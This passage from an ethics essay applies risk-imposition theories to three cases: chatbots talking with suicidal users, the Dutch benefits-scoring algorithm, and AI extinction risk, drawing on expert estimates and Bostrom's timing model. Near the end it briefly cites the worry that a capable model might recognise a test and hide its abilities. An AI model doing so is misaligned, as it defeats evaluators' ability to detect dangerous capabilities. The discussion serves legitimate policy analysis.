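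These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these people would have had suicidal thoughts without a chatbot. In 2024, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 seriously considered suicide, according to a figure cited by Platformer. OpenAI's detection system also flags some people who are not at risk, just as a test for a rare disease flags some healthy people. To judge the risk, we need to know how ChatGPT's replies affect the people who are in danger.

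OpenAI said that an updated model had cut the rate of undesirable replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but did not say what rate remained. It could be about 1%, down from 3%, or about 0.1%, down from 0.3%. If 1.5 million people each received one important reply a week, about 16,000 of them would get a bad one each week at the higher remaining rate, and about 1,600 at the lower. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the model's replies met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%, but the company says that these tests don't represent ordinary use.

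Some evidence suggests that chatbots can help. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among Therabot users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, a larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. But researchers monitored the conversations, so the result may not apply to an unmonitored general chatbot. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. This evidence is weaker because it relies on users' own accounts and has no comparison group.

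The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* gives the most direct recent evidence of failures. The institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought it should have. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13.

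OpenAI disputes the findings about alerts. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, quotes a spokesperson as saying that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said at the end of October that it had strengthened its system for estimating users' ages.

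Families have sued OpenAI over deaths. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported an early case, brought in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself. By 1 December 2026, San Francisco's superior court had 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

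States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. Eight more filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI answered that "no system can be perfect" and that it would keep adding safeguards.

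The lawsuits show that many people blame ChatGPT, but an allegation doesn't establish that it caused a death. The trials and tests don't show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent, and nobody can work out the net effect from the figures OpenAI has published. That effect could change the result of a test that compares total harms with total benefits.

### A small rate among a billion users

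Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT's worst replies cause 500 deaths a year and its best replies prevent 800. Averaged over a billion users, the 500 deaths are a risk of 1 in 2 million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. But this average is as misleading as the one for hang-gliding, because the risk falls almost entirely on people in crisis. If 10 million users have a suicidal conversation during the year, their average risk is about 1 in 20,000, a hundred times the average for all users.

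OpenAI can also recognise many of these people while they are typing, since it estimated their numbers by detecting their conversations. On Frick's view, a company owes people a reasonable effort to find out who is at risk, and OpenAI already has a system that can do this. Ex ante contractualism should therefore judge a reply by the prospects of the person who receives it, given what the company knows or could easily find out. That person's prospects are no better if many other users enjoy the product.

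The 800 lives saved outnumber the 500 lost, so on these figures a total ban would be worse than leaving ChatGPT as it is, on either a test of totals or an ex post comparison. But OpenAI has other options, such as better crisis referrals. If these would prevent 300 of the 500 deaths without losing any of the 800 lives saved, those 300 people could reasonably reject a principle that let the company omit the referrals. Keating would require the safeguard even if it annoyed enough users to fail a cost-benefit test. The eight people in the robotaxi example have a weaker complaint if nobody yet knows how to prevent their injuries without giving up the cars.

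Adults can accept some risk for themselves. They can also agree to a safeguard in advance, for example by nominating a trusted contact in ChatGPT. But someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may not be competent to consent, and having accepted the terms of service months earlier is a poor substitute.

Children's consent is weaker still. Parents could consent on a child's behalf, but they would need to know about the risk, and they are falsely reassured when an alert fails to arrive. The strict limit on enrolling children in medical research applies to studies that offer them no direct benefit, whereas ChatGPT offers teenagers some benefit. OpenAI writes in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. It compares keeping teenagers from AI until adulthood to asking an earlier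 generation to avoid the internet.

This is a strong argument against banning teenagers from AI altogether. But a chatbot can help with algebra without holding long, unsupervised conversations about suicide, so the benefit of that help cannot justify the risk of those conversations. A better defence of the conversations is that some teenagers have nobody else to talk to, and that a child with abusive parents may stop talking if the company will alert the parents. Such a child still needs help from a person, which is a reason for referrals outside the family and for exceptions to parental alerts, but not an excuse for missing a quarter of the referrals.

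Under most of the accounts, a general chatbot for informed adults would therefore be permissible if it leaves those in crisis better off and its operator adds every effective safeguard it reasonably can. For children, limited uses such as schoolwork would be permissible, but open-ended emotional conversations would not be until the crisis safeguards work reliably. Compensation alone could not justify the risk, because a child who has died cannot be compensated. Reliable data on deaths caused and prevented, or independent tests showing that the chatbot misses almost no referrals, could greatly strengthen the case for wider use.

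California already requires safeguards of this kind. Under SB 243, in force since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by violations can sue. Unlike the driving permit, the law doesn't require a company to show that its chatbot is safe before releasing it.

### A benefits system that treated foreigners as a risk

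Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded the whole benefit back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, and left families tens of thousands of euros in debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

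From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was Dutch. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of why the model had given someone a high score. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

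The model was only part of the cause. Officials came to suspect many of the parents in other ways, and people decided that a family could lose everything over a missing signature. But the model directed this harsh system towards foreigners, which an overall error rate would not have revealed.

Suppose human officials decide a million applications and wrongly refuse 2% of them, whatever the applicant's nationality. A new model makes half as many mistakes:

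| Applicants | Wrongly refused by officials | Wrongly refused by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 citizens | 18,000 (2%) | 4,500 (0.5%) |
| 100,000 foreigners | 2,000 (2%) | 5,500 (5.5%) |
| Total | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (1%) |

The model does less total harm if each wrongful refusal does similar damage. But a foreign applicant could reasonably object even before anyone has made a decision, because her chance of a wrongful refusal has almost tripled so that other people's could fall. That objection carries weight under ex ante contractualism, and the arrangement would be unfair by Hansson's criterion. The same objection doesn't apply to the robotaxis as long as they lower the risk for every group.

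Now suppose the model wrongly refuses 1% of both groups. It then improves everyone's prospects, so a woman it wrongly refuses can no longer complain that the office should have kept the old system. But she can still complain about her own refusal, because she met the conditions for the benefit and the office owes it to her even if the model decides 99% of cases correctly. A low error rate can justify using a system, but the office must still correct any error it knows about.

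Investigating every complaint might use up the savings that made automation worthwhile. That may be a good reason not to investigate refusals that cost someone a few euros, but it isn't when a family loses its home by mistake, since no taxpayer saves anything comparable. An office could also reduce the harm by continuing to pay while it checks a suspicious claim, so that a wrongly flagged applicant loses little.

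Compensation is more promising here than for a suicide or a fatal crash, because the applicant's loss is financial, but it has to arrive quickly. The Dutch government offered victims at least €30,000 each, but a payment years later cannot restore a marriage or undo a childhood spent in debt. Consent offers little protection, since someone who needs the benefit to pay for childcare can hardly refuse the system that decides her claim.

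Most of the accounts would permit an automated benefits system if it had similar error rates for each group, gave reasons that applicants could challenge, and had its mistakes corrected quickly. The same conditions apply to hiring and credit. A rejected job applicant is harder to compensate because it may be unclear whether she would have got the job, so employers have more reason to test a system for unequal error rates before they use it.

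European data protection law gives people some protection against significant decisions made entirely by machine, including in many cases a right to human review. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Human review would not have been enough in the Netherlands, where officials looked at the cases without knowing why they were considered suspicious. The AI Act's duty to control risks to fundamental rights could help once it applies.

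### How the accounts judge the three cases

| Account | Driverless cars | Chatbots and suicidal users | Automated benefit decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefits against total harms | Permits them on city streets; freeways unproven | Depends on deaths caused and prevented, which are unknown | Permits a system that reduces the total damage from errors |
| Rights that others may override | Permits them if the company compensates those it injures | Permits them only if the good greatly outweighs the risk | Permits honest errors if the office corrects them; rules out discrimination |
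| Individual consent | Covers passengers only | Covers informed adults, but not children or many people in crisis | Fails, because applicants need the money |
| Public authorisation | Strong where a regulator can restrict the permit | Weak, because no public body approves a release | Requires a lawful system and a real right of appeal |
| Compensation | Works for injuries that money can repair | Fails for deaths | Works if payment is quick and complete |
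| Fair shares | Permits them if every group becomes safer | Requires people in crisis to share in the benefits | Rejects errors concentrated on one group |
| Ex ante contractualism | Permits them if each person's risk falls | Requires a good prospect for each person known to be in crisis | Rejects a system that worsens one group's prospects for others' convenience |
| Ex post contractualism | Permits them, because they spare more people than they newly injure | Rejects failures that a reasonable safeguard would prevent | Rejects ruinous errors, but may permit small ones that the office quickly corrects |

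## Catastrophic harms that would fall on everyone at once

Suppose that AI carries a 1% chance of human extinction over the next ten years. Spread evenly over the decade, this gives every person on Earth a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's ceiling for the public. It also amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A regulator who limits the risk to each individual would therefore reject this risk as firmly as one who considers total expected deaths.

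At lower probabilities, the two approaches give different results. Risk D, the 1 in 8 million yearly chance that everyone dies, is 800 times lower than HSE's ceiling and within the range HSE calls broadly acceptable. A technology could stay within the ceiling while carrying a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, which adds up to about 1% over a century. The ceiling is a sensible limit for a chemical plant, whose worst accident would leave nearly everyone alive, but it doesn't account for how many people would die together.

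HSE's criterion for large accidents does so only up to a point, because it sets the same maximum frequency for an accident that kills 50 people as for one that kills eight billion. D is rare enough to pass. If the tolerable frequency instead fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that killed everyone would be 1 in 800 billion a year, and D would be 100,000 times too likely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a less strict limit for AI, a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction per year. D is about 12 times as likely as his limit allows, and the 1% risk is 100,000 times as likely.

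### How likely people think extinction is

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A 2022 forecasting tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, about human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

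People inside AI companies have given higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects more recent estimates, including ones from Evan Hubinger (Anthropic's head of alignment) and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

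| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% (median) |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |
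| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

These estimates disagree less than they seem to because they concern different events. Humanity could lose control of its future without dying out, and Williams's figure assumes that governments and companies do nothing. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers the current risk low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

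But some of the disagreement is real. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts him at 50%. Hinton has said that the higher figure is his own judgement, which he lowers out of respect for colleagues who disagree.

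Estimates also vary with who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% before hearing the speakers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the researchers' question, but these answers add little evidence because the models learned from what people had written.

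Spread over a century, the researchers' median of 5% is a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000, five times HSE's ceiling. The superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year, half the ceiling. Whether AI exceeds HSE's limit on individual risk therefore depends on which group's estimate is used. Both estimates exceed Russell's limit, the superforecasters' by a factor of almost 5,000. Even 0.01% over a century, the top of LeCun's range, would be 100 times Russell's limit.

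### Deciding when the probability is in dispute

A regulator could average the estimates, giving more weight to the more credible ones. Suppose she is 90% sure that the danger is imaginary but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Hubinger's figure of 10% is right. She should then act on a 1% chance of extinction within ten years, which is ten times HSE's ceiling. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger therefore has to be extremely confident that it is imaginary.

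A few extreme estimates can dominate an average, and in the researchers' survey the mean is more than three times the median. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, hesitates to rely on expected values when the probability is very small. He thinks the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction deserve serious weight, but he won't declare the risk forbidden on that basis alone. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd results, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a world catastrophe.

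A 1% risk isn't tiny in this sense. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the car across a bridge that is opening, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Passengers can refuse without deciding how to reason about tiny probabilities.

Another approach is precaution, which means acting on a serious danger before anyone has measured it well. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend margins of safety wide enough to cover the uncertainty in the estimates. But a regulator who always assumed the worst would base policy for everyone on Yampolskiy's view, and delaying a cure can also be fatal. Precaution therefore needs a test of which dangers are credible enough to count. Extinction from AI would pass any reasonable test. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents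 gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

Häggström would instead put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show before a release that the risk is small. This fits the individual-based accounts well, because the people exposed did not choose the risk and cannot inspect the model, while the developer has the evidence and stands to profit. It also does not require agreement on a probability, because it settles only that the developer must hold back the release when the evidence is missing.

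No developer could prove that it meets Russell's limit. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 100 million trials, a tester would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure, and nobody can run such trials when a failure would mean human extinction. Häggström adds that tests cannot cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Placing a strict burden of proof on developers would therefore amount to a ban for now.

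That is an objection only if the ban would be unreasonable. Vacuum cleaner makers don't have to prove that a new model won't cause human extinction, because no credible expert thinks it might. A more practical standard for AI would be that independent reviewers with full access can rule out a serious danger using the best available methods. The August Risk Report didn't meet even this standard, since METR found it inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

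Any limit on catastrophic risk has to cover all releases together. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for AI's benefits, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström points out that this limit cannot apply to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

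### What the exposed could be offered

Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so a developer could only pay people in advance. At $10 million per expected death, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would cost $10,000 per person. For eight billion people, that is $80 trillion a year, or roughly two-thirds of annual world economic output. Using lower values for poorer countries would reduce the total, but only by treating their citizens' lives as worth less.

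Häggström accepts that universal consent is out of reach, because one person's refusal would stop everything. He asks instead for democratic consent from voters who understand the danger and have had the chance to make it an election issue. Such a vote would have real authority over a small risk that nobody can avoid sharing, but much less over a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death, because the majority must respect the basic rights of the people it outvotes.

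A risk of extinction can be unfair even if a billionaire and a farm worker face the same chance of dying, because some people would lose more than others. A newborn would lose a whole life, while someone aged 95 would lose a few years. The benefits of taking the risk could also be very unequal, so on Hansson's criterion the farm worker could still ask what she gets in return and why she had no say.

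Ex ante and ex post contractualism give the same answer about extinction, because everyone lives or dies together. Under both, each person's objection is to her own death, discounted by how unlikely it is. The question is then whether AI offers each person enough to make up for that risk. Faster email plainly would not make up for a 1% chance of death within ten years, but a much longer life might.

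### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that people now alive could gain from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, even if it carried a large risk of extinction. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make this danger a serious subject. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics do, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

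His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence arrives safely, it lowers everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk would still be 33%.

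Bostrom then asks how long to delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk, given that some people will die before they can benefit. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is just over nine years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because after that people would lose more expected years of life by waiting another year than they would gain.

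In a later version of the model, Bostrom gives less weight to distant years and to each extra year of a very long life, and assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good. The best delays are then about one year and eight years. He also thinks researchers would learn most from studying the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is ready, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it.

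Bostrom's simplified death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. To match a life expectancy of 40 years, he gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the population. At that rate, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to about 6%. Starting from 20%, this would take around 11 years instead of eight months, or somewhat less if we account for today's population growing older.

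The model also depends on who receives the treatment. Suppose that superintelligence raised life expectancy to 1,400 years for one person in ten and left it at 40 for the rest. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 176 years, and the break-even risk would be 77%. But nine people in ten would accept a risk of death for no benefit. Bostrom's argument therefore applies to each individual only if nearly everyone gets the longer life.

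The argument would also be weaker if ordinary medicine could slow ageing. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify waiting much longer, for example launching in 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and one reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called this a glaring omission.

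Another commenter pointed out that the arithmetic is the same if x is the share of humanity that dies. The model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance of extinction and to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model only calculates the effect on life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that people may object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. This is a fair reply, but in making it Bostrom concedes that longer life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

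Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient decides about her own operation. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that one can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, so a company cannot cite it as permission.

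### A dying patient and a healthy child

Bostrom acknowledges that the best time to launch differs from person to person. If the only alternative were never to launch, and success meant 1,400 years of life, a patient with one year left and a ten-year-old with 70 would both gain from a launch even at a 90% risk. If success meant 20 extra years, the patient should still accept a risk of up to 95%, but the child should accept no more than 22%.

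They differ even more about waiting. If the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it will be about 2.4% in 20 years. A child in a rich country has only about a 1% chance of dying in those 20 years.

| | Chance of benefiting from a launch now | Chance of benefiting from a launch in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with one year left | 80% | Almost none |
| Child with 70 years left | 80% | About 97% |

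The patient and the child's parents both understand the facts and are being reasonable. She wants to launch now because she has little to lose, and they want to wait because the child would lose little by waiting.

A contractualist who compares the patient's and the child's objections one at a time could easily favour the patient. Delay would deprive the patient of an 80% chance of a longer life, while an early launch would reduce the child's chances by only about 17 percentage points. If success adds 20 years, each stands to lose about 16 years of life expectancy.

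Bostrom adds that the case for an early launch is stronger if we give extra weight to people who are badly off, because the old, the sick and the poor usually have the most to gain from it. He rejects the "full cup" view, which holds that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so the young should come first. He argues that extra years may seem worth little only when illness and loneliness fill them. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

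The child's better answer is that if the launch goes wrong, the people who launched it will have killed him, whereas if they wait, the patient will die of her disease. A patient who needs a kidney cannot demand that a healthy child face a 20% risk of death to provide one, even though she has more to lose. This argument relies on a difference between harming people and failing to save them, which people who defend deciding by totals reject. It also weakens as the risk falls. At Russell's 1 in 100 million a year, the child's objection would be trivial beside the patient's, so her claim is a strong reason to make the technology safe quickly.

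### What would be lost besides the living

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the larger difference was between the two wars, not between peace and the first war as most people would expect, because only the second war would end a history that could last for hundreds of millions of years.

Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people could yet live on Earth. If they all count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, instead of 8,000 if only people alive today count. Bostrom's 2026 paper set future generations aside, and including them can change the result greatly. One commenter recalculated the case with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations.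 The best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

Accounts based on what each person is owed struggle to explain this loss. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so the developer has not violated their rights and they cannot reject its principles. A contractualist can count only what extinction does to people who exist, though that includes more than their deaths. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that much of what we do, from cancer research to raising children, would seem pointless if we knew humanity would end soon after our own deaths.

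People living now can therefore object to extinction for the sake of their grandchildren or the causes they have worked for. But the loss then depends on how much they care. When Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people in 2019, most did not find extinction uniquely bad. Häggström thinks that arguing about the distant future is an impractical detour, since the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act. That is true of a 1% risk within ten years. But in a case like D, where each living person has only a trivial complaint, the main reason for caution may be the value of the future, which individual rights do not cover.

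### Catastrophes that leave survivors

An engineered pandemic would probably kill some people and spare most. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament also estimated the probability, by 2100, of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The AI experts' median estimate was 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%. Both figures are well above the same groups' estimates for extinction, which suggests they expect most such disasters to leave survivors.

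For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about AI risks over the following five years. They counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in losses, so a purely financial disaster could qualify. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. The study treats these estimates as summaries of the experts' beliefs.

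Suppose, though, that each such catastrophe would kill a million people. The average person's risk of death would be about 1 in 170,000 a year, well below HSE's ceiling. But the catastrophe would have almost a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year, more than 200 times the frequency that HSE tolerates for an accident that kills 50. Most of the protection against disasters of this size therefore comes from limiting their frequency rather than individual risk.

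A catastrophe that leaves survivors also lets some people gain at others' expense, which extinction would not. After a pandemic, the survivors would go on enjoying the cures and cheaper software for which others had died. People in poor countries could also object that they would be more likely to die and would receive less of the benefit. The experts in the Delphi study judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for addressing them.

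No company could pay compensation for a million deaths, but survivors could punish those responsible and change the rules. Public authorisation is therefore worth more for these risks than for extinction risks, because voters who survive a mistake can correct it.

The benefits that might justify a pandemic risk are also easier to separate from the danger. Most people can use a chatbot that won't help them modify a virus, so both versions of contractualism, like Keating's standards, forbid a developer from removing a filter just for their convenience. The developer can still give vaccine researchers access that the public doesn't have, after verifying their identities. A small remaining risk could then be acceptable if a public body had set a limit on how often such a catastrophe may happen and independent reviewers had found that all developers' combined risk stayed within it.
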